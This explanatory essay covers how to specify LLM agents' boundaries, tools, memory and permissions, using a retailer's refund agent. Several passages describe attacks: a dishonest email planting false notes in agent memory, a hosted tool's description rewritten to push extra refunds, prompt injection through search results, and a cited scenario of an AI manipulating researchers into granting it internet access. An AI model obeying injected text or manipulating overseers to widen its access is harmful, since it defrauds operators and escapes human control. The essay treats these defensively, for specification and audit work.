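Engineers who verify a system part by part often write a contract for each part. The contract states an assumption about the part's surroundings and guarantees how the part will behave as long as that assumption holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes such contracts for language-model agents. Because these agents behave partly at random, each guarantee holds with a stated probability.

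The paper's example is a hospital robot instructed to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the patients and bring water if they need it. The first layer of checks guarantees that the plan includes only authorised places and breaks no policy. The second layer relies on that guarantee and checks the plan against the current state of the building. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows the robot to use the badly lit corridor to Room 12 only below a certain speed. The last layer relies on the second to keep the robot within its certified domain, and controls the movement itself.

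If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each probability is 0.99, the bound is 0.97. If each is 0.6, the bound is −0.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The paper therefore claims a useful bound only when the individual probabilities are high enough.

A contract for the refund agent might assume that the order records are accurate and that the provider pays no more than once per order. It might guarantee that no single refund exceeds $200 and that 99% of refunds go to valid claims. This test assigns whatever the contract assumes to the environment and whatever it guarantees to the agent. Of the four tests, it is closest to the purpose of an operating domain, which also specifies when a claim about a system holds.

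The test has a loophole, though, because a developer can write any assumption into the contract. If the contract assumes that no customer ever lies, the retailer can guarantee almost perfect decisions. "If A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a contract whose assumption never holds can never be broken. Somebody has to check the assumptions against real customers. Another weakness is that the test sorts statements rather than things, and one thing can appear in both an assumption and a guarantee.

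### Several boundaries for one system

Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes some facts about a system but not others. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with programs that learn to play video games, which commonly shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking can count as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent, and the program plays the same either way.

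The theory about the program does change. Jiang's smallest example has two situations that occur equally often and only one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell them apart, and the only estimate of the reward it can form is 0.5. If the blurring belongs to the environment, there is a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, so the estimate is exactly right. If the blurring belongs to the agent, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the estimate is wrong in both cases. A standard type of guarantee on the average reward, simplified for this example, is

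v ≥ v* − 2√ε,

where v* is the best achievable average, here 0.5, and ε is the average squared error of the best available estimate. Under the first description ε is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. Under the second ε is 0.25 and the guarantee is −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. The program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

Jiang points out that the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. By analogy, the share of wrong refunds in ten thousand claims will be the same whether a specification lists the $200 cap under the agent or the environment. The choice does affect what the retailer has to assume and what it can promise based on those assumptions.

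Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments that includes a boundary between the agent and its environment. In one of their examples, taken from Niels Bohr, a person wields a stick that can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and lacks a formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. For a specification, though, some choices do seem better than others. The retailer has to answer for the settings it chose, which is a good reason to draw a boundary around them.

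Aviation uses two boundaries at once. According to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD much as the car industry does, but applies the term to any AI-based system and, by extension, to a single machine-learning constituent of one. For example, an aircraft might have a camera and an image model that finds the runway. The camera is part of the aircraft's equipment, and the aircraft's operating conditions include visibility and the runway markings. For the image model, the camera's resolution, exposure and mounting angle are operating conditions, because they determine what kind of picture it receives. Fitting a new camera therefore changes both the aircraft's configuration and the model's environment.

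Christensen and colleagues represent a domain as a region in a space with one axis for each parameter, and their examples of parameters include the car's current speed. This representation does not distinguish parameters the developer controls from those that depend on the weather. The hospital robot's certified domain similarly includes the availability of its own sensors. The sensors are part of the robot, but their availability is a condition for the layer that decides whether the robot may proceed.

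### Eight items of the refund agent

In the table below, the agent is everything the retailer configures. The retailer's own refund tool enforces the cap. The control column follows Sutton and Barto strictly, so its entries depend on what the agent itself can change.

| Item | Control | Copying | Machine and world | Assumption and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Environment, read literally | Agent | Agent | Agent |
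| Instructions | Environment | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Refund cap | Environment | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Stored memory | Both | Agent, if the copy includes it | Both | Both |
| Order records | Environment | Environment | Environment | Environment |
| Customer | Environment | Environment | Environment | Environment |
| Payment service's behaviour | Environment | Environment | Environment | Environment |
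| Network access | Environment | Agent for the limit, environment for the connection | Agent for the limit, environment for the connection | Agent for the limit, environment for the connection |

The order records, the customer and the payment service are part of the environment by all four tests. The agent cannot change them at will, a copy of the agent running elsewhere would encounter different ones, the project did not build them, and the retailer can only make assumptions about them.

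The model version, instructions and cap belong to the agent under every test except control. The control test differs because Sutton and Barto's agent is only the part that makes decisions, and their environment is everything that part has to deal with. That boundary suits someone training a model, but an auditor who wants to know what the retailer set up needs a different one.

The test can be repaired by considering what the retailer sets in the agent, which is the definition of configuration, instead of what the agent can change. The model version, instructions and cap then move to the agent's side. Including everything the retailer can change at will seems too broad. The order records would move as well, because the retailer owns the order database and could edit any row in it. But a record is supposed to show what a customer bought, and the retailer cannot choose that freely without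 making the record false.

Network access falls on both sides of the boundary between agent and environment. It includes the retailer's rule about which addresses the agent may contact, and also whether a connection works at a given moment, which depends on cables and other companies' servers. Connectivity in a vehicle's ODD mixes the two in much the same way.

### Stored memory

Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent keep notes between conversations. After six months it has several thousand, such as a note that a customer reported a broken kettle in March and sent photographs. The harness shows the model the relevant notes before each new claim. Two refund agents with identical settings can treat the same claim differently if their notes differ.

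The agent controls what it writes in a note but not what customers tell it. Sutton and Barto allow part of the state to be based on memory of past sensations, so memory can be on the environment's side of the loop. Park includes memories in the world when he describes an agent's workplace, but his job description lists memory under the specification. In a contract, memory appears both as a guarantee and as an assumption. The agent might guarantee that it notes only what the order records confirm, and in the next conversation it assumes that its notes are true. The guarantees and assumptions of the hospital robot's layers are linked in the same way.

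Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* describes an idealised set-up that helps explain why it is hard to say whether memory belongs to an agent or its environment. A Cartesian agent receives sensory information and sends out actions, and nothing else crosses the border. A psychedelic mushroom violates that border because it changes how a person thinks instead of just giving them something to see. A dishonest email that gets a false note into the refund agent's memory is a little like the mushroom, because it changes how the agent handles later claims, even after the email is gone. If the agent is only the model, the note is ordinary input, so the email breaks the border only if the agent includes its notes.

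Several agents can share one memory. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing the code of agent programs, gives the example of an agent that searches the web and can hand work over to another that sends emails. The two share memories through a stored session, so the second agent's memory can include something the first read on a web page. That text could then influence an email the second agent sends.

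The rules for the agent's memory are configuration, because the retailer decides whether the agent keeps notes, what it may write and when the harness deletes them. The memory's contents are an environment attribute, because they can change while the configuration stays the same. The exception is when the retailer loads a fixed set of notes and switches off writing, because the notes are then more or less extra instructions.

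If the retailer tested the agent with an empty memory, it has little evidence about how the agent behaves with five thousand notes. An operating domain could state how many notes there may be, how old they may be and who may have caused them. But the agent wrote the notes itself, and a developer could excuse a bad decision by pointing out that the notes were wrong and the agent was therefore outside its domain. The specification also has to include the guarantee about what the agent may write, or the agent's own mistakes will be treated as faults in its environment.

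### Naming the system

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is natural to think that a different boundary defines a different agent. On that view, the question "Is the refund cap part of the agent or its environment?" is incomplete, because "the agent" could refer to several systems.

If the system is the model alone, the model version is the only one of the eight items inside it. The model's supplier might reasonably define the system this way, since it does not know what instructions its customers will write. If the system is the configured agent, the model version, instructions and cap are inside, while the order records, customer and payment service are outside. Stored memory and network access each have a rule that is inside and a changing condition that is outside. If the system is the retailer's whole refund operation, including its staff, database and network, the order records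 and the notes are inside as well. The customer and the payment service are outside the system under all three definitions.

The auditor in the refund example wanted to know the conditions under which the agent works. The configured agent is the natural system to describe for the auditor, since the retailer set it up and would have tested it. If a specification starts by naming the exact configuration, there is little doubt about whether most of the eight items belong to the agent or its environment, except for what the agent has written in its own notes.

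## Tools: part of the agent, part of the environment, or the interface

Naming the exact configuration doesn't make it obvious where the refund tool belongs. The retailer chose the tool, so it looks like a setting, but part of it runs on a payments provider's computers, which the retailer does not control. Textbook writers, researchers who train agents, and companies that build them each have a usual way of classifying tools, and these classifications differ mostly because the groups do different jobs.

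### Three conventions

Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence describes a "task environment" under four headings, which *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the chapter, lists as performance, environment, actuators and sensors. Actuators are the parts through which an agent acts. An automated taxi's actuators include the steering wheel, brake and horn, while its environment includes roads, pedestrians and customers. The brake is therefore part of the task environment but not part of the environment. Alex explains in *Task Environments*, another set of notes on the textbook, that task environments are essentially the problems to which rational agents are the solutions. The controls belong in the statement of the problem because the designer of an automated taxi driver has to know what controls it will have.

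The same chapter also counts the brake as part of the agent, because it defines an agent as a program plus an "architecture", the computing device with its sensors and actuators. This definition describes the finished agent, while the four headings are closer to a brief for its builder. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another textbook, allows a person to be part of an agent. An expert system (a program that gives advice) can form an agent together with the human who supplies its observations and carries out the task. By that reasoning, a clerk who paid refunds on a program's advice would be part of the refund agent, and so would the refund tool.

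Reinforcement learning has a mathematical reason to make actions part of the problem. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment as

⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩.

S is the set of possible states, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. P gives the probability of each next state, and R gives the reward. Ω and O cover what the agent can observe, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent is a policy, which assigns probabilities to the actions in A given everything that has happened so far, so defining the agent requires A.

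Let J\*(A) be the highest expected reward that any policy choosing from A can achieve. If A′ contains every action in A plus a new one, and the old actions still have the same effects, then

J\*(A) ≤ J\*(A′),

because a policy that ignores the new action is still available. Adding a tool can therefore raise the best possible score, and two models with different tools are not working on quite the same problem. A real model may still do worse with the extra tool, for example by calling it at the wrong moment.

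The set of actions is partly a designer's choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an example of a robot that collects drinks cans and can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or recharge. Sutton and Barto leave recharging off the list when the battery is high because it would always be foolish, even though the charger is still there. A retailer would be making the same kind of choice if it withheld the refund tool from an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

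Environments for training and testing language models often come with tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers can host themselves, which includes utility tools and knowledge bases. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of over 200 influential papers on such environments, records the action space as an attribute of each environment. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) uses a broader definition. It announces a shared collection of environments, built with Meta, that define the tools, programming interfaces, credentials and execution context an agent needs for a task, "and nothing else". Hugging Face intends these environments for deployment as well as training. Under this definition, much of a deployed agent's configuration would count as part of its environment.

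The company Prime Intellect publishes a library for building environments. Its *Overview*, which documents an older version of the library, divides an environment into a dataset, a harness and a scoring rule, and lists the tools under the harness. The newer version divides it into a taskset, a harness and a runtime (the place where the program runs), and the tools have recently moved to the taskset. Prime Intellect explains the change by saying that modern evaluations involve running coding agents, which come with their own tools, and that testers need to be able to run arbitrary tasks.

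A coding agent working on one of these tasks can therefore have two sets of tools. It brings one set with it, and the environment defines the other, which Prime Intellect calls a "toolset" and which compatible harnesses can install. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* defines the agent as a combination of harness, model and runtime policy, so the agent keeps the harness's tools when it moves to its next task, but not the toolset. This division seems sensible for a laboratory that runs many agents on many tasks, but it is less useful to the retailer, which has one agent doing one job.

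Product engineers treat the tool list as a setting of the agent, as in OpenAI's and Google's guides. This helps them keep track of who chose what. If the refund agent pays a bad claim, the retailer's engineers need to know which tools it had that day, and they can compare the list with last week's. The list itself should be treated as a setting because the retailer is responsible for it, even if some of the things on it are not settings.

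### Affordances

AI governance uses the word "affordances" for some of this. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) define a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world", such as internet access. They define an AI system as a model, its prompts and its retrieval databases, which are stores of text that the system can search. They count plugins, tools and robotic actuators as affordances, along with guardrails and the number of people the system interacts with.

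Sharkey and colleagues list deployment decisions, guardrails and security measures as ways for developers to control affordances, and recommend auditing any proposal to change those affordances. So the retailer could not avoid responsibility for the refund tool by calling it part of the environment.

The distinction helps them separate what a system could do in principle from what it can do now. A model that knows how to browse the web can't browse without a connection. In their terminology, giving it one adds to its "contextual capabilities" but leaves its "absolute capabilities" the same. They also note that a plugin gives a system both access to an interface and text that teaches the model how to use it. They count prompts as part of the system, so a plugin belongs partly to the system and partly to its affordances.

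*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps the earlier definition of an affordance, and treats permissions as a further way to limit what a system can do with an affordance it needs for its task. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) instead uses the word for a "dynamic link" between subjects and objects, and applies this idea to how OpenAI's safety framework encourages or permits various actions by the company's leaders. An affordance in this sense is a relation rather than a resource, so a specification that uses the word should make clear which meaning it uses.

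### The NIST taxonomies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on agents' tools with about 140 experts, then published two taxonomies in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025). The first sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive, reason or act. The order-lookup tool helps it perceive, and the refund tool helps it act. Reasoning tools include calculators and scratchpads, which may involve almost nothing outside the agent, so it makes little difference whether they count as part of the agent or the environment.

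The second taxonomy combines what a tool may do with where it does it. NIST fills in the combinations with examples of agent systems:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents to answer questions | Using a specific application | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns describe permissions, and the rows describe what the agent finds when it uses them. If somebody points the coding agent at a stranger's repository, it moves down a row even though its tools and permissions haven't changed. NIST acknowledges that some ways of classifying tools "may invoke things beyond the tool". That is a weakness if the aim is to classify tools, but it is useful for defining an operating domain because it shows permissions together with what the agent finds.

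The refund agent's tools fall into different cells. Its order lookup is read-only and its refund tool has constrained write access, both in a fairly trusted setting. But its email tool handles messages from anyone who has the address.

NIST also mentions reliability as a possible basis for classification, and asks whether a given model can use the tool consistently and whether the tool itself is reliable. The retailer can learn how consistently its model uses the tool by testing its agent. The tool's own reliability depends largely on the payments provider and may change over time.

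### Four layers of one tool

A tool is easier to classify as part of the agent, the environment, or the interface once it is divided into layers. The refund tool has at least four, and different people can change different layers.

| Layer | In the refund tool | Who can change it | Would the retailer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to call | An entry in the tool list, with a working credential | The retailer; the provider can cancel the credential | Yes, though it may learn of a cancelled credential only from failed calls |
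| Description | The name, inputs and explanation that the model reads | Whoever supplies the text | Yes if it wrote the text, otherwise only if it checks |
| Code | The program that checks the amount and sends the request | Whoever runs the program | Yes if it runs the program, otherwise perhaps not |
| System behind | The payment service and the customers' accounts | The provider, its users and the agent itself | Only from notices, errors or results |

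The right to call is the clearest case of a setting, although the access rules that come with it raise questions of their own.

A tool's description is easy to overlook. The model usually never sees the code, so it has to decide when to use the tool from its name, inputs and description. Suppose the description changes from "Refunds an order" to "Refunds an order. Use this whenever a customer is unhappy." The agent would probably issue more refunds, even with the same code and returns policy, because the new sentence is in effect an instruction. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a new system prompt could change a system's capabilities enough to need another audit, and the same could be true of a new tool description. Google considers deceptive descriptions on third-party tools a key risk because they can trick an agent into doing something harmful.

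The last two layers, the tool's code and the system behind it, are distinct because a command can succeed without producing the intended result. *Agents and Environments* gives the example of an agent that issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. Even if the code works perfectly, the message may get lost, the shop may have run out, or the price may change before the purchase goes through. The system behind the tool can also be a simulation, and an agent might read the same tool descriptions there as in production. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation has a guide to how tools behave in each.

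An environment attribute can change while the configuration stays the same, so the agent's right to call a tool is configuration and the system behind the tool is environment. Whether the tool's description and code are configuration or environment depends on who supplies them. If the retailer writes the description and runs the code, both are configuration. If another company supplies them afresh each time the agent starts, they are environment attributes, even though the description goes into the model's prompt alongside the retailer's own instructions.

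The same sentence in a tool's description can be configuration in one set-up and environment in another. So can the model version, which the retailer controls only if its settings name an exact release. The retailer can also turn the description into a setting by saving the text it tested and having the harness refuse any other. It can't do this with code on another company's server, so it has to rely on that company's promise to keep a given version running, or test the tool's behaviour regularly.

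### A hosted tool that changes overnight

Suppose the retailer replaces its own refund code with a tool run by a returns company. The harness connects to the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, and fetches the tool's description from the returns company's server each time it connects. The tool takes amounts in cents, so the retailer keeps its $200 ceiling by setting the harness to block any amount above 20,000.

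One night the returns company switches the unit from cents to dollars and updates the description to match. The model reads the new description and handles ordinary claims correctly, requesting 80 to refund an $80 kettle. But the harness still blocks only amounts above 20,000, which now means $20,000 instead of $200. A customer with a $1,500 fridge could get a full refund without anyone reviewing the claim. The retailer's settings haven't changed, but its spending limit now has almost no effect.

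If the returns company changes the code but forgets to update the description, the model keeps sending 8,000 to refund the kettle, and the tool tries to pay $8,000. A sensible payments provider would refuse to refund more than the customer paid, so customers with valid claims would get nothing. The requests in the agent's log would look the same as before the change, so the retailer would find out only by noticing the refusals or hearing from customers.

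The company could also change only the tool's description, perhaps by adding a sentence telling the model to call the tool before replying to any complaint. Refunds would go up, and the retailer's engineers would find no recent changes of their own. The new sentence would be in the log if the harness saved the full text the model saw, but someone would have to think to look there.

All three changes undermine the retailer's test results, because the tool has the same name but is no longer the one it tested. An entry such as "refund tool: enabled" would stay true in all three cases. A condition such as "the refund tool takes amounts in cents" would be false from the first night in the first two. The retailer could check that condition automatically by comparing each day's description with the tested one and making a small refund on a test account. The comparison alone would catch the third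 change. An auditor would need to see both the entry and the condition, because the entry records that the agent has the tool and the condition states how the tool must behave.

The retailer can't write down every fact about another company's software, but it would be enough to start with the facts that its own settings rely on. The cap relied on the unit, and the instructions may rely on the tool refusing a second refund for the same order.

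### One line of configuration

An auditor can infer quite a bit from the refund tool's entry. The tool takes an order number and an amount, so there must be orders and some way of paying customers. Under the original set-up, each call either pays up to $200 on one order or fails. The entry does not mention gift cards or split parcels, but a tester who knows the tool would think to ask how people paid and what they received. The tool limits the kinds of problems that can occur, so the list of conditions worth testing is manageable.

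Now suppose the retailer replaces the order-lookup tool with a web browser, because its staff look up orders on a web page. This change also takes one line of configuration. The browser has only a few actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, but depending on the page, a click might open a photograph of a kettle, accept a contract or delete an account. In the notation of Li and colleagues, A is small, but S, the set of possible states, includes much of the web. With a shell, which lets the model type commands to a computer's operating system, even A is practically unlimited, because the model can write and run new programs.

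A browser also gives an agent access to other tools. Sharkey and colleagues use "reachable capabilities" for what a system could do with the affordances it has and those it could obtain. In their example, a system that can't add two six-digit numbers can browse to a calculator app and use that. A tool list that includes a browser therefore also covers the tools that websites offer, including some that didn't exist when the retailer wrote the list. NIST gives logging in, using a wallet, and adding to a calendar or a social media account as examples of separate types of tool, but an agent with a browser and the right passwords could do most of these.

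WebArena gives some idea of how much a tester has to add. Its websites cover online shopping, social forums, collaborative software development and content management, and its tasks can involve several browser tabs and different user roles. An agent could use the same browser on all of them, with the same entry in its tool list, but good results on a forum would be rather weak evidence about how it handles a shop's checkout, and weaker still about an online bank.

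The same tool can be narrow or open-ended depending on its configuration. A shell on a sealed computer with three files and no network connection has a much smaller environment than one with internet access and live passwords. NIST observes that many developers constrain tools such as code execution that might otherwise be unlimited. In those cases, a reader can learn far more about the agent's situation from the sandbox settings, network rules and credentials than from the word "shell".

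A tool that can change very little may still expose the agent to a wide range of input. The retailer's email tool can only read and answer messages, but the messages it reads can come from anyone and contain anything. NIST mentions filters on perception tools as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection from search results, which has the same cause. The people an agent reaches through a limited tool can also give it more access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers, and that manipulates them into giving it internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises a similar concern about users who don't know enough to refuse.

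An auditor reading a tool list could therefore check what each tool can change and who can write the text it returns. The refund tool's entry and description more or less cover both. The email tool's entry and description show what it can change, and anyone can write the text it returns. For a browser, the tool list shows neither, so the retailer has to name the sites, accounts and kinds of page on which it has tested the agent.

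## Permissions: a relation between an agent and a resource

The refund agent's tool list shows that it can call the refund tool, but not whose orders it may refund or how much it may pay. Permissions set those limits. Each permission relates the agent to something outside it, such as the payments account, so permissions are not just settings of the agent. The retailer chooses some of them, but other people can also change what the agent may do in that account.

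### The access matrix

The standard picture of permissions is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971) described in *Protection*. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on that thing. Lampson called the rows "domains", but he meant sets of powers, such as those of one user's account, not operating conditions.

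A small, made-up matrix for the retailer could look like this:

| | Order records | Payments account | Support inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Read | Refund up to $200 | Read, reply |
| Returns clerk | Read, edit | Refund up to $1,000 | Read, reply |
| Finance manager | Read | Refund any amount, change limits | None |

The top row shows that the agent may look at orders, pay small refunds and answer email. The middle column shows that three parties can pay refunds from the payments account. "Refund up to $200" is in both the row and the column, so it describes both the agent and the account.

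Mathematically, the matrix is a function A(d, x) whose value is the set of operations that d may perform on x. A permission depends on the resource as well as the agent, even when it is written as a description of the agent. For example, the description "may refund up to $200 from the retailer's payments account" can be true of an agent, but it would stop being true if the retailer closed the account, even if the agent itself did not change.

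Lampson's rules for editing the matrix also let parties change a cell through either its row or its column. A party with "control" over a row can remove entries from it, and a party that "owns" a column can add entries to it in any row. Lampson left open whether an owner should also be able to remove entries, although most systems allowed it. In the retailer's case, the engineers have something like control over the agent's row, and the finance manager has something like ownership of the payments account, so either could change what the agent may do with the money.

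### Access lists and capabilities

Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so Lampson described more compact ways to store it. An access control list is stored with the resource and records who may do what with it. It is the resource's column without the empty cells. A program holds capabilities, each of which identifies a resource and grants access to it. Together they make up the program's row. The support inbox probably has an access control list of the accounts that can open it. The agent's payments credential is more like a capability, although anyone who copies the string can also use it, which stricter capability systems prevent.

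*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, even when they record the same cells of an access matrix, because the matrix shows permissions at one moment and the two methods differ in how permissions change afterwards. In the access-list systems the paper covers, the power to edit the list comes with the resource, so the resource's owner can change an agent's access without changing the agent. In capability systems, each program manages its own capabilities and can pass them to other programs it has access to.

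Access lists also tend to name user accounts, because administrators can't easily keep track of every running program. If the refund agent signs in to the order database with the clerk's account, the database can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. The agent can then edit order records even if its own row doesn't permit it. A specification that lists those records as "read only" describes only what the retailer intended.

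### The permission that takes effect

When a program acts on behalf of a signed-in user, both the program and the user need permission. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, Alice tries to open a file in OneDrive, an online storage service, with a separate application. OneDrive opens the file only if it is in Alice's own drive and she or her administrator has let the application read her files. The example leaves out shared files, which the real service also handles. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses the term "effective permission" for the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do.

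The resource may also have rules of its own, such as a refusal to refund old orders. If C is the set of operations that the credential grants, U the set that the user may perform, and R the set that the resource accepts, the effective permission is

E = C ∩ U ∩ R,

which contains only the operations found in all three sets.

Suppose the refund agent acts for whichever clerk is signed in. The retailer's tool caps refunds at $200, a new clerk may refund up to $150, and the payments provider accepts refunds up to the price paid, within 180 days of purchase. For a recent order, the most the agent can refund is the smallest of $200, $150 and the price, which is $80 for an $80 kettle and $150 for a $400 fridge. These limits can change without anyone editing the agent. If the finance manager raises the clerk's limit to $1,000, the agent can refund up to $200 for the fridge. If the provider shortens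 its window to 90 days, the agent can no longer refund a four-month-old order.

Permission to read can grow in the same way. In an example from Microsoft's *permissions overview*, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read only what Tom can read, including files that colleagues share with his team. When a colleague shares another folder with the team, the application can read that too, and the new files may come from people whose documents the developer never used in testing.

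The overlap isn't a universal rule. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets customers attach policies to both users and resources. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within a single account these two kinds of policy combine as a union, so an operation is allowed if either policy allows it and neither explicitly denies it. The owner of a storage folder could therefore give an agent access by editing only the folder's policy. Other policies, such as limits an organisation sets for all its accounts, narrow the result by intersection.

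Engineers can't always work out in advance what an agent is permitted to do, and often the practical way to find out is to have it try. AWS customers need additional permissions to see organisation-wide limits in the AWS console, and may have to ask an administrator whether one of those limits is blocking a request. Microsoft warns developers that an application's request for access can fail for any reason, because administrators at the customer's organisation have the final say.

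Some permissions also depend on circumstances. In a guide for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define attribute-based access control, in which a rule can take into account the user, the resource, the operation and sometimes "environment conditions". For example, the retailer might allow refunds only during office hours. Such a rule includes a time of day, as an operating domain might, but it isn't evidence that the agent handles claims worse at night. The retailer may have picked office hours because its accountants are at work then.

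### What an agent can bring about through others

An access matrix shows what each party may do directly. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), call this permission and distinguish it from authority, which also covers effects that a program can cause through others. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. (*Capability Myths Demolished*, which shares two authors with this paper, uses "authority" simply for access, so it's worth checking which meaning a writer has in mind.)

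The refund agent shares the support inbox with the clerk, who can refund up to $1,000. Suppose the agent tells a customer that $900 is due and that a colleague will pay it. If the clerk pays whatever the agent has promised, the agent has the authority to bring about refunds of up to $1,000. If the clerk checks every order first, the agent has much less authority. The matrix and the agent's configuration are the same in both cases, and only the clerk's habits differ.

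Miller and Shapiro note that permissions alone still give a safe upper bound on authority, if one assumes the worst about everybody's behaviour. For the refund agent, this bound is a refund of any amount, because the clerk could pass a request on to the finance manager. Knowing how people and programs actually behave gives a tighter bound. An auditor estimating how much damage a bad email could do would probably find the tighter bound more useful, but it is valid only as long as the clerk keeps checking.

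What counts as a permission also depends on whose rules one consults. The payments provider's matrix might list "refund any amount" for the retailer's credential, since the provider does not know about the $200 cap. The retailer's matrix lists "refund up to $200" for the agent. Both are correct. Miller and Shapiro describe permission as "relative to a frame of reference" and authority as invariant. The agent can get the same amount of money paid out whichever matrix one consults.

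### The confused deputy

A program with exactly the right permissions can still use one of them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler recorded statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

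Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the company and the user and could not separate the authority it got from each. The refund agent is in a similar position. Its permission covers every order, but a customer is entitled to claim only for his own. If a customer emails the order number of a neighbour's fridge and the agent refunds him, the agent has used the retailer's permission for the customer's purpose.

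In Hardy's remedy, the user gives the compiler access to a file along with its name. The compiler then uses the user's access to write the user's output and its own access to write the statistics. For the refund agent, the harness could check who the customer is and give the refund tool access only to that customer's orders until the conversation ends. The agent could still be tricked into refunding too much for the customer's own kettle.

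Hardy explains that the compiler's code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong when they added the permission. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Users had always chosen file names, and this part of the compiler's environment had been harmless before the new permission. A retailer that gives its agent a new permission therefore has to re-examine conditions it has already tested, including ones that caused no trouble before.

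### What the agent may do, can do and will meet

An entry such as "refunds up to $200: yes" invites a reader to treat it as the answer to three separate questions:

- What may the agent do?
- What can it do reliably?
- What will it meet when it does it?

The entry specifies only what the agent may do, which can differ from what it is able to do. In human organisations, too, an employee may know how to do a job and still need a signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use this comparison to propose that companies rate an agent twice, once for its technical ability and once for how much autonomy they allow it.

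Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, define five levels of capability and five of autonomy. An agent's capability level limits how much autonomy it can be given. For example, an agent that can complete tasks defined by people, but can't plan its own way to a broader goal, gets at most a level at which people supervise its work. The company assesses risk to choose a level within that limit. Zheng and colleagues rated a data engineering agent in use at ExxonMobil as highly capable and deliberately held it at a lower level of autonomy.

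Their framework accounts for the conditions an agent will meet through its risk assessment. Risk depends partly on whether people can undo an action, so they treat a coding agent that commits changes to a repository differently from an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. The capability level, by contrast, is a rating of the agent itself. That makes it easy to use in a company with many agents, but it can hide large differences in how well one agent performs the same permitted action under different conditions.

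Suppose the retailer runs 450 old claims of $150 each through the refund agent. Customers paid for 400 of the orders with a single card, and the agent decides 396 of those claims correctly, or 99%. They paid for the other 50 partly with gift cards, and the agent decides only 31 of those correctly, or 62%. Its usual mistake is to send the whole refund to the bank card. All 450 refunds are within the agent's permission.

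Let q(c) be the share of claims that the agent handles correctly in condition c, and P(c) the share of claims that arrive in that condition. The share it handles correctly overall is

Σ P(c) q(c).

If 2% of claims involve gift cards, this comes to about 98%. If 30% do, as might happen after Christmas, it falls to about 88%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of claim than it was in November and has the same permissions. The retailer can estimate q by testing its configuration, but P depends on how customers pay. The permission affects the sum only by determining which claims the agent may settle.

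### Autonomy as a design decision

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability tests. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should decide an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and operational environment. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their five levels correspond to the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency.

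The paper's example agent has a model that can use a computer, tools such as web browsing and code execution, and an environment, which is an ordinary computer it shares with the user. The paper keeps this specification fixed, gives the agent the same research request at all five levels of autonomy, and describes how its behaviour would differ. The specification has separate headings for the model, the tools and the environment, and the level of autonomy is a further choice.

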